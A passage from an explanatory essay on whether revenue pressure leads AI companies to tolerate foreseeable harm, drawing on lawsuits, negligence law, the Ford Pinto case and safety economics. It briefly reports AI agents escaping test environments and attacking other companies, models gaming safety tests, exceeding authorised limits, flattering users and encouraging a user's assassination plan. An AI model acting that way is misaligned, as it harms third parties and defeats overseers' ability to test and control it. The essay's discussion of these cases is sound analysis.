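# Do Commercial Motives Lead AI Companies to Tolerate Foreseeable Harm?

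## What the dispute is about

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to general-purpose AI models that write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Very large numbers of people use products built on these models, including the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few users come to harm or use the products to harm someone else. Families, campaigners, economists and former employees disagree with the companies, and with one another, about whether the need for revenue leads the companies to tolerate harm they could have foreseen.

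A single decision illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 100 million weekly users and learns that each week about one user in a million, or 100 people, comes to serious harm through what the chatbot writes. Its engineers can build a filter that would prevent half of these cases, but the work will take three months, and some subscribers will leave because the filter will also block harmless conversations. May the company keep the service running in the meantime? If it does, some 1,300 people will come to serious harm before the filter is ready. If it suspends the service, 100 million people will lose something they use, and the company will give up three months of revenue while its rivals keep operating. It could also restrict the service until the filter works, for instance by shutting out minors or cutting off very long conversations.

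These figures are invented, but their scale is realistic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. With so many users, even a very rare failure harms people every week.

The harm in the example is *foreseeable* because a reasonable company in the same position would expect it, even if it could not tell who the victims would be. The filter is a *safeguard*, here meaning any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a service, including training, monitoring, age checks and limits on access. An *externality* is a cost of a company's activity that falls on others rather than the company. The company loses money directly when subscribers leave, but the injuries cost it little unless a court, an insurer or an angry public makes it pay.

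### How AI companies earn money

Individuals pay a monthly subscription for a better chatbot than the free version. Businesses pay for access to the models, often based on how much they use them, and use them to write software or build them into their own products. Advertising is the newest source of income. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea unsettling and a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the company expected about $1 billion a year from advertisements, roughly 2% of its total revenue.

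Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, according to its president. Anthropic has long leaned toward business customers too. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. This complicates the simplest accusation, that a company keeps a dangerous chatbot running for the revenue it generates, because the best-known deaths involve private individuals, a group that now provides the smaller share of OpenAI's revenue. But OpenAI could still lose subscribers if it made its chatbot stricter, and advertising gives it a new reason to care how many people use ChatGPT and for how long.

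OpenAI's revenue has so far not covered its costs, chiefly the computing power needed to train and run models. The company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Landymore gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter. OpenAI was therefore spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Investors cover the difference, and they watch growth. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that sales had been flat for two months, at about a fifth below the company's target, and that OpenAI was struggling to complete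 a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its price.

However, Forlini also reports that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet against an expected outflow of $45 billion for the year, enough for almost three years at that pace. A pause of a few weeks would not have bankrupted it. The pressure comes from the terms investors will set for the next funding round and from the stock market listing the company plans for 2027.

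Anthropic's position is different. Its prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Rijo notes that $72.4 billion of this came from non-cash accounting charges. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that cash flow over those months was positive, at $3.9 billion. He also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with commitments that large needs its sales to keep growing, even when it is not losing cash today.

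### Where safety and revenue meet

Revenue and safety conflict most clearly over the release date, because a model earns nothing while its maker holds it back. OpenAI held one back in September 2026. According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, the company found that the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised. The decision supports the companies' claim that safety findings can stop a product. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of revenue, since business customers have little use for software that exceeds its instructions, and a bad release might have cost the company more than a cancelled one.

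Testing before release also takes time, and it has become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so an extra month of testing gives less certainty than it once did. This weakens a company's grounds for declaring a model safe and makes it harder to say afterwards that a longer test would have caught the fault. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards when their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

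After release, the choices are less visible. A company sets its chatbot's default behaviour, including how readily it agrees with people and when it refuses or ends a conversation. A small change to these defaults reaches every user at once, as happened when OpenAI released a flattering ChatGPT model in 2025. Age limits shrink the audience, age checks irritate adults, and these measures may still fail. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and technology, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens and found that its guardrails did not work as promised. An assessment of what a company has spent on safety therefore has to consider both whether it has announced safeguards and whether they work.

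Monitoring staff, who read alarming conversations and decide whether to close an account or call the police, earn the company nothing directly. A company can also withdraw a model, but it then loses the income from that model and breaks whatever its customers have built on it.

### Who does the harm, and to whom

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. That scheme suits a survey of causes, but an argument about blame depends more on who acted, who was harmed, and whether that person had any dealings with the company.

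Sometimes the victim is the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had failed to break off the conversation and had given him information about methods. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that he had misused the product. It also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, which is relevant to what it could foresee. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had drawn up a plan for her to reduce her medication, which she followed before a fatal seizure. In cases like these the company had a relationship with the victim and had the conversation on its own servers. The dispute is about what the company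 should have noticed, and how much of the outcome was due to illness or the user's own choices.

A user can also harm other people. Before a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, he had consulted ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and the widow of one victim has since sued OpenAI. The victims had accepted no terms of service and gained nothing from the product, so the harm to them is a clear externality. But the gunman made the decision to kill, and OpenAI can say that he is to blame and could have found the information elsewhere. Its critics ask what the company could have seen and whether it should have stepped in. This is why the word "misuse" matters. When OpenAI applied it to Adam Raine, it treated a case of harm to a user more like a case of harm by a user, where the user carries most of the blame.

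In the third situation, nobody gives a harmful order. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision, had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. "The AI itself was the attacker," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute said of the OpenAI case in a comment published by the news site Common Dreams. No customer was involved and the agents were working inside the company, so the charge that a company kept a service running for the money does not directly apply. If commercial pressure played a part, it did so by leading the company to build and test agents faster than it could learn to contain them. The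 companies also cannot easily claim that the general danger was unforeseeable. Rijo notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

### Three views

Bereaved families, their lawyers and many campaigners argue that an AI company that knows its service will hurt some people, and keeps it running because it earns money, has judged that harm acceptable. They blame the company for the harm even if it did not want to hurt anyone and could not have identified any victim in advance.

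Economists and some former employees focus more on incentives than on the character of executives. A company keeps the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong, so it tends to spend too little on safeguards. Competition and investor demands make this worse, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

The companies' executives and like-minded investors reply that safeguards are continuously improving and that profit pays for the improvement. They add that withdrawing a service also harms the people who have come to rely on it.

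Some writers hold more than one of these views. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) blames the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic for harms that researchers had long predicted, then asks what could move them to add time and cost when their competitors would not. These points are in tension. If caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, one that skimps on safety is behaving as its rivals would, which seems to excuse it. But every company in the race could offer the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible. Anthropic's position gives the economists some support. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its development of more capable models unless the whole industry does.

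The companies' reply is likewise compatible with much of what the economists say. Safeguards can improve every year and still fall short of what a company would have bought if it had borne the full cost of the harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and that most such efforts remain voluntary. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on safety and finds that even the highest-graded ones are retreating from earlier commitments.

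### Influence, wrongness and liability

People on all sides tend to conflate three claims: that the profit motive influenced a decision, that the decision was wrong, and that the company is legally liable for what followed. Each can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

Commercial motives influenced a decision if the company would have decided differently with no revenue at stake. Internal messages, the timing of decisions and testimony from people who were in the room can help to establish this. Such influence is less damning than it may sound, because the law expects companies to consider money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its directors must balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of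 the people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Directors who ignored revenue would be neglecting part of that duty. Critics argue in *OpenAI Report Card* that OpenAI, which has a similar form, gives investors' returns too much weight in this balance. The profit motive can also favour safety, as when a company repairs a fault because customers are leaving over it.

Whether a decision was wrong depends on what the company knew, which safeguards it could have used, what they would have cost, and what users would have lost without the service. Suppose the company whose chatbot harms 100 people a week keeps it running while its best engineers work on the filter, and bars minors until the filter is ready. Revenue has probably influenced that choice, but many people would still defend it. Few would defend the company if it shelved the filter because subscribers would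 leave. A company can also decide wrongly without considering money at all, through carelessness or because it sincerely believed a bad test result was a fluke.

Courts decide liability by their own rules. In an ordinary negligence claim, the person suing must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed in it, and thereby caused the injury. A company that behaved badly may therefore owe nothing if nobody can prove that its chatbot's words caused a death. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even where no fault is shown, so it may owe a great deal without having behaved badly. Early rulings often settle less than the headlines suggest. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed a mother to proceed with her suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output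 as protected speech, but the mother still had to prove her case.

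## The case that running a service with known risks makes a company culpable

Critics who blame AI companies for harm to users usually rely on an argument that people have long made against the makers of cars, drugs and machines:

1. The company knew that its service would seriously harm some people.
2. It could have prevented some of that harm at a reasonable cost.
3. It gained by not doing so.
4. Therefore it is to blame for the harm it could have prevented.

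Millar supplies all three premises in his essay of September 2026. He writes that researchers had "predicted, identified, and studied" the harms of AI for years, including deception, false information and people's habit of treating machines as human. He calls these problems "relatively tractable" and describes an economy that "incentivises and lavishly rewards" the companies' risk-taking. He also spreads the blame more widely than the numbered argument does, arguing that the long preoccupation with the danger that AI might wipe out humanity drew money and attention away from everyday harms and left the law too permissive. But he does not say what any particular remedy would have cost, so the claim that prevention was affordable still needs proof in each case.

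The argument depends mostly on the claim that the company failed to take precautions it could have taken. Without that claim, it would condemn every railway and hospital, since their managers also know that some people will come to harm. The company's gain matters less. A charity that ran a dangerous chatbot carelessly would also be to blame, even though it earned nothing. Gain helps explain why a company held back, and it is fairer to ask the company to pay because it kept the money it saved.

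### Intention, omission and complicity

No AI company wants its users to die, and many moral philosophers judge intended harm more harshly than harm a person merely foresees. The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, allows a person to cause foreseen harm through a legitimate act if the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it, and if the good achieved is large enough to justify the harm. Under this principle, a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some neighbours will die, acts differently from one who bombs the neighbours to spread terror, even if the same number die.

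An AI company resembles the pilot who aims at the factory, since it earns nothing from a user's death. But the principle protects it less than it may seem to, because most versions also require a person to reduce the side effect where possible. A pilot who could have spared the neighbours by attacking at night has no excuse for attacking at noon, and a company that leaves out a cheap safeguard is in the same position. The distinction between means and side effect is also less clear if a company makes its chatbot emotionally engaging to keep users subscribed, because it then intends their attachment, though not the suicide of someone who became too attached.

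Lawyers use a broader notion of intention. The California Court of Appeal quoted the rule in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Under this rule, a person intends the results he desires and also "those consequences which he knows are substantially certain to result". Read literally, this would mean that every carmaker kills intentionally, because each one knows that some of its cars will kill somebody. Critics of AI companies have a stronger case if they concede that the harm was unintended and argue that the company should still have prevented it.

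People also tend to judge doing harm more harshly than allowing it. Pushing a man into a river seems worse than failing to pull him out. A company that overlooks a user's plan for a shooting seems only to allow harm. A company whose chatbot encourages a suicidal user is closer to doing harm, because its servers produce the words and it chose how to train the model. Even when a company only fails to act, it has more responsibility than a bystander because it built the service and invited the public to use it, much as someone who digs a pit in a public path is responsible for fencing it.

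Critics often accuse an AI company of complicity when a user harms somebody else, but criminal lawyers define complicity narrowly. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), an accessory in the United Kingdom must have intentionally encouraged or assisted the crime. Very little encouragement is enough. For example, a husband who answers "oh goody" when a man says he will kill the husband's wife has encouraged the crime. Krook applies this to Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who in December 2021 told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested Chail, who had a crossbow, in the grounds of a royal residence, and the sentencing judge later found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

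Krook thinks a human friend who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But software cannot form a criminal intention, and the judge did not examine Replika's liability. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by a machine whose behaviour its maker could not predict, and Krook sees such a gap here. Moral complicity covers more cases than criminal complicity. A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man muttering about burning down his house shares the blame for the fire, even though he did not want it. He is blameworthy because he heard the man, whereas an AI company can often say that it did not know what a user had told its chatbot.

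### Victims known only as a number

Before any harm occurs, a company knows its victims only as a statistic. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, by the Vanderbilt University economist Viscusi (2015), explains the standard way economists price such risks. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for a job that will kill one of them, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. That sum is called the *value of a statistical life*, and the US Department of Transportation was using it at the time to decide whether a safety rule was worth its cost.

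Viscusi argues that after a death, jurors give more weight to the loss of a named person whom a safeguard might have saved than to any estimate of costs and benefits. They have a point, because the people behind the statistic were always real, and not knowing their names does not excuse a company. But each user faced only a tiny risk beforehand, and might reasonably have accepted it for the sake of the service, as people do when they drive. This defence assumes that users understood the risk and got something in return, so it is weak for children and fails for bystanders such as the people shot at Florida State University.

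### When is a safeguard too expensive?

American judges have a well-known way of deciding whether a precaution was worth taking. Judge Learned Hand proposed it in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L:

B < P × L

If the precaution would remove only part of the risk, the burden has to be compared with that part.

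A hypothetical service with 100 million users causes 20 serious harms a year, each valued at $10 million, for an expected annual loss of $200 million. A safeguard that halves the number of harms prevents $100 million in losses a year and costs $30 million a year to run. Because the safeguard costs less than the losses it prevents, a company that omits it is negligent.

Now suppose the safeguard also annoys people, which costs the company $150 million a year in revenue. If all of that lost revenue counts as burden, the total burden is $180 million, and leaving the safeguard out is no longer negligent. Whether the company is negligent therefore depends on how much of the lost revenue should count.

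There is good reason to count some of the revenue lost to a safeguard as a loss to society. Subscribers leave because the service has become worse for them, perhaps because it now refuses harmless questions, and the fees they will no longer pay roughly measure what they have lost. But the company's lost revenue can be much larger than the loss to society. If the subscribers move to an equally good rival, the rival gains what the company loses. The company also saves the computing power it would have used to serve them. And if some customers paid only because the chatbot's flattery had made them dependent on it, their departure is a benefit of the safeguard. Revenue can also understate the loss, since free users pay nothing and many subscribers value the service at more than its price.

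| How the $150 million is treated | Total burden | Harm prevented | Is omission negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $30 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Counted, less $100 million saved on computing | $80 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Counted in full | $180 million | $100 million | No |

The most defensible approach is to count what users and others lose, and to treat the company's revenue only as evidence of that loss. Omission is then negligent if the missing $150 million in revenue reflects a real loss to them of less than $70 million. California's rules on defective design support this approach. A jury instruction that one side requested in the Pinto case listed the financial cost of a better design and its "adverse consequences to the product and to the consumer". The list was not exhaustive, but it did not include the maker's lost sales.

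Viscusi's own standard leads to a similar result. He argues that a company should provide the level of safety that consumers would choose if they fully understood the risks. In the example, the harms cost $2 per user per year, so the safeguard is worth $1 to each user and costs 30 cents to run. An informed user would want it unless it lowered the value of the service to them by more than 70 cents. But consumers' preferences are a poor guide when the victims are bystanders, who would want the safeguard no matter how much it annoyed subscribers.

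Such a calculation may justify rejecting one safeguard, but it does not justify rejecting a cheaper one. Suppose a narrower filter, active only in very long conversations, would prevent eight of the 20 harms, cost $10 million to run and lose $20 million in revenue. Even counting all the lost revenue, the filter would cost $30 million and prevent $80 million of harm.

The value the company assigns to each harm also matters. Viscusi notes that the value of a statistical life is about ten times a worker's lost earnings, which usually make up a large part of what courts award after a death. If the company valued each harm at $1 million because it expected to pay about that much in court, it would put the benefit of the original safeguard at only $10 million. It would then refuse to spend $30 million on the safeguard, a decision that would be both profitable and negligent.

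### From negligence to conscious disregard

A company can be negligent without having thought about the danger, and it then normally owes only compensation. If it knew of a serious risk and went ahead in the hope that nothing would happen, lawyers may call it reckless. *Conscious disregard* is more serious, and means knowing that injury is probable and deliberately doing nothing to avoid it. In California, it can justify punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish and deter.

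The Supreme Court of California set out this test in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). The complaint alleged that the defendant was an alcoholic with a previous crash and several drunk-driving convictions, and that he had been drinking at the wheel while transporting alcohol for his job. The court held that a claimant must show that the defendant "was aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct" and wilfully and deliberately failed to avoid them, but not that he wished to injure anyone. It also endorsed an earlier view that recklessness alone is not enough. Three years later, the same court applied the rule to companies in another case against Ford. *Woolstrum v. Mailloux* quotes the three-part form it used, which requires that the defendant knew of the consequences, that injury was probable, and that the failure to avoid it was deliberate.

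The word "probable" is hard to apply, because a drunk driver will probably get home safely on any one trip. Chief Justice Rose Bird, who dissented in part, thought that malice required harm to be substantially certain or at least highly probable, and that driving home after a few glasses of wine did not meet that standard. She contrasted such a driver with someone who widely markets a dangerous drug without proper warnings, knowing that injury will probably result.

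Her contrast counts against a company with 100 million users. In the invented example, each user has a one-in-five-million chance of serious harm in a year, yet somebody will almost certainly be harmed. A large seller can therefore know that injury is probable even when no single customer is in much danger. However, Bird's drug seller also gave no proper warning. An AI company that discloses a remaining risk and works to reduce it is not deliberately failing to avoid the consequences.

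The California statute also now requires claimants to present "clear and convincing" evidence, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains, and the conduct must be "despicable". If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have had the guilty knowledge or approved the conduct. Krook describes a "many hands" problem in business, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible. For example, an engineer may have known that a filter was failing and a manager may have cut its budget, without either knowing what the other knew.

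### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968 as a small car that would weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The project was rushed, and styling dictated much of the engineering. Ford put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of crushable space, far less than in any other American car. In Ford's own tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. The results reached the executives who approved production.

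On 28 May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived but was permanently disfigured.

The Court of Appeal, which had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims, listed fixes available to Ford. A shield between the tank and the axle housing would have cost $2.35 per car, and a nylon bladder inside the tank between $5.25 and $8. For $15.30 per car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that Ford's top managers knew of the danger and the cheap remedies, and went ahead to save money.

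The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages and about $2.8 million in compensation, which fell to about $2.5 million after a deduction for money he had already received from others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced sum, finding substantial evidence of conscious disregard. The appeal court agreed with Ford that the test should refer to probable rather than possible injury, but concluded that the trial judge's looser wording had not misled the jury.

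The judges wrote that an award which a company can write off as a cost of doing business has no deterrent effect. By that standard, the $3.5 million award against Ford was modest, at about 0.05% of its net worth and 0.4% of its 1976 profit (an arithmetic error in the opinion makes both percentages roughly ten times too small). An April 1971 Ford report had estimated that waiting until 1976 to add protective liners to the fuel tanks would save $10.9 million across the affected models. Ford also faced other Pinto claims, which the judges considered when they refused to restore more of the jury's award.

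Lilly Gray's family received $559,680 but no punitive damages, because relatives in California could not claim them for a death. Her estate could have claimed them because she survived for three days, but not if she had died instantly. The judges admitted that this difference was hard to explain rationally.

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz examined the famous Ford Pinto memo and found that the best-known account of it was wrong. In that account, given in Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford waited eight years to improve the car because an internal cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that earlier changes would not be profitable. As WardsAuto summarises Schwartz's findings, the memo concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally, not rear-end crashes or the Pinto. It was intended for federal regulators, who themselves put a value on lives, and it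 did not suggest that paying victims would be cheaper than redesigning a car.

The court based its finding on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and the April 1971 report, not on that memo. The passages the judges reproduced from the report compare the cost of the liners with the timetable of a proposed federal standard and do not count lives. The judges accused Ford of "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but judging by those passages, Ford was at fault for leaving lives out of the comparison.

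A different jury acquitted Ford in a criminal prosecution over the Pinto in Indiana. The law professor Richard Epstein wrote that Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles because of local prejudice.

Viscusi finds that the press and juries punished American carmakers in the 1970s and 1980s simply for making detailed studies of safety and cost. He thinks this helps to explain why General Motors later avoided the subject, which should worry critics of AI companies too. In 2014 General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. Its 315-page internal investigation mentioned no safety studies of the switch, and the company had told officials to avoid the word "defect". The government fined it $35 million for failing to report the problem, or about $2.7 million per death, which is less than a third of the value of a statistical life.

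Viscusi does not prove that the earlier verdicts caused this silence, and a company may have other reasons to keep quiet. But if a written record of a risk is what makes a company culpable, its lawyers will advise against writing one. An AI company that counts the suicidal users its chatbot fails is producing evidence for lawsuits against it. A fair version of the argument must therefore blame a company for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. It should also give a company credit for studying a danger if it acted on the results.

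### Does every large service have victims?

A defender of the AI companies can condemn Ford and still reject the comparison. A $2.35 shield did not make the Pinto a worse car, but a stricter chatbot may be less useful to millions of people. At this scale, no amount of spending will bring the number of victims to zero. Viscusi quotes an example from Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the Supreme Court, about a rule that would cost $100 billion and save ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that someone who favoured such a rule should be willing to pay an extra $48,077 for a car that cut the risk of death by 5%, which few people would do. The Pinto jury heard that Ford had no duty to build the safest possible vehicle.

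This is a good reply to anyone who infers blame merely because the victims were foreseeable, but it does not answer a critic who can name a safeguard, its cost and the harm it would have prevented. Critics often cannot name all three. In the Pinto case, a trial revealed the price of each repair to the cent. An AI company knows how many subscribers it lost after its last change to a chatbot's behaviour, but outsiders can usually only guess. A company that says a safeguard would cost too much should therefore have to show its figures.

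### Knowing in general and knowing about one user

AI companies also reply that they know only that some unknown people will be harmed, not that a particular danger exists. In a pending suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a similar obstacle in copyright law. Courts are reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's infringement without evidence of specific knowledge, and a developer can also argue that its AI is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

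How much a company must have known to be culpable depends on what critics say it should have done. Nobody at Ford had heard of Lilly Gray, but a better tank would have protected every buyer, so general knowledge of the danger was enough. Likewise, an AI company can change how its chatbot answers everyone without knowing anything about any individual user. OpenAI knows that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, so it has reason to look for a remedy.

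Before calling the police, a company needs some reason to think that the particular user is dangerous. If it reported every violent remark, it would send officers to the homes of many people who were only writing fiction or venting anger. OpenAI's reply in the Florida case is therefore a better answer to the charge that the company should have warned somebody than to the charge that ChatGPT should have answered the gunman differently. Such a reply would be much weaker if a company's own staff had already flagged the account.

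### When the user makes the final choice

The gunman in Florida decided to shoot, and a company can argue that his decision broke the chain of causation between its product and the deaths. Lawyers call such a decision an *intervening act*. Traditionally, a free, deliberate and informed act by another person relieves earlier contributors of responsibility. The rule reflects the respectable moral idea that adults are responsible for what they do. But courts make exceptions where the later act is the danger that made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken front door after a series of burglaries cannot put all the blame on the next burglar.

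Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that causation is likely to decide the negligence claims against chatbot makers. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm, so a chatbot need not have been the only cause. Much then depends on how free the user's choice was. A healthy adult who plans a murder for months chooses more freely than a 16-year-old with suicidal thoughts or a man who has lost touch with reality.

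What the chatbot contributed also matters. The user's decision matters most if the chatbot only repeated facts found in any library, but the defence that the user acted freely is much weaker if it praised the plan, as Chail's chatbot did. Criminal courts punish people who encourage a murder even though the murderer acts freely. In such a case, the company's lack of intent is a better defence, but it does not help against a claim of negligence.

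When no user gives a harmful order, a company has no human choice to point to and can say only that it did not foresee what its system would do. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, no outsider had decided on the attack. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI system's independence can shield the people behind it by obscuring what they foresaw and intended, while the system itself has no legal personality and cannot be sued. They propose that courts examine how the system was built and treat its safety features as evidence of how much care its makers took.

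A company that was plainly negligent may still win in court. In the invented example, the missing safeguard would have prevented ten of the 20 harms each year, so the chance that it would have helped any one victim is exactly one half. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must show that the chance was greater than one half. On the statistics alone, all 20 victims would lose, although the company's neglect had injured ten of them. Chat logs may help some victims prove their claims, if they show that the safeguard would have stopped a particular conversation before the harm was done. The moral argument does not need such proof, because the company is to blame for ten injuries a year even if nobody can tell which ten.

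## How revenue and competition can lead a company to spend too little on safety

If no court will make a company pay for the injuries it causes, the company saves little money by preventing them. Economists start their explanation of the problem with this gap between the harm a company causes and what it pays for that harm. A company that considers only its own costs and gains may spend less on safeguards than the people affected would choose, even if it knows exactly what each safeguard would achieve.

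### Why a company may not bear the full cost of harm

Customers can take their money elsewhere if a company harms them, an option bystanders don't have. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes from the economic literature on accidents that market forces give a company some reason to protect its customers and much less reason to protect anyone else. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but this conclusion rests on research into older industries. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images of people who never consented to them. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, none of which appears in the accounts of the company whose model produced the image.

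Customers can demand a safer product only if they can tell which one is safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubt that AI users can, just as ordinary people cannot judge aviation software (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so the worry came from inside the industry. They add that companies also have trouble measuring how dangerous their own systems are, and that an overconfident company will spend too little on safety without meaning to.

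Harm that is delayed or hard to trace costs a company less than immediate, obvious harm. An answer from an AI product may depend on a model from one company, an application from another and how the user phrased the question. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes it hard to link an injury to any one design choice, especially because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Suppose a company does $10 million of harm this year and will have to pay for it in ten years, without interest. If it can earn 10% a year on its money, the debt costs it about $3.9 million today. If only two in three victims can prove what caused their injuries, the expected cost falls to about $2.6 million, roughly a quarter of the harm.

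A company also cannot lose more than it owns, which can leave it with too little financial reason to prevent large harms. If a start-up with $50 million in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $5 billion of harm, the expected harm is $5 million, but the start-up's expected loss is at most $50,000. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Trout cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce it.

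Two factors complicate the theory. First, some of the money a nearly bankrupt company spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so precautions effectively cost it less, though this hardly matters for very rare disasters. Second, the owners lose future profits if the company fails. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, find that the effect of this depends on what is most likely to bankrupt the company. If it is a lawsuit, the company may take even more care than society would want. If it is poor profits, the company takes less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take.

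Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the ordinary sense, meaning that they have too little money to pay the damages they might owe. OpenAI, with $130 billion on its balance sheet, could pay damages for any of the deaths now before the courts. The argument about judgment-proofness applies more strongly to small companies and to a catastrophe too expensive for any company to cover. Evans and Gilpatric's point about poor profits may be more relevant to OpenAI, which still runs at a loss. Trout also cites studies of other industries in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

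Managers may have less to lose than the company does. John Downer, whom Trout quotes, observes that they stay in their posts for a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. If a disaster happens once in 50 years on average, a manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of leaving before it happens, while a bonus for growth arrives much sooner. Psychologists have also found that people often treat very small risks as zero. Trout suspects that this habit and overconfidence are common in an industry of young companies with optimistic founders.

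Finally, a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Askell and colleagues list what the first company to market can gain, including customers who find switching inconvenient and early access to scarce hardware, data and researchers. They also concede that later entrants often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, a company loses less by delaying a release.

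Competition can discourage safety research in particular, because much of its cost is fixed. A testing method that costs $40 million to develop costs 40 cents per user for a company with 100 million users. If four companies share those users equally and each develops its own method, the cost rises to $1.60 per user. If one company publishes its method, the other three can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay for the research.

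### A model with one company

A simple calculation shows how large the resulting shortfall can be. Suppose that a company spends s million dollars a year on safety, and that this leaves expected harm of 100/s million dollars. Spending $1 million leaves $100 million of harm, and each doubling of the budget halves the harm. Society bears both the spending and the harm, so its best choice is the value of s that minimises

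s + 100/s

The total cost is lowest at s = 10, where one more dollar of spending prevents one dollar of harm. The remaining harm is then also $10 million, so the total cost is $20 million.

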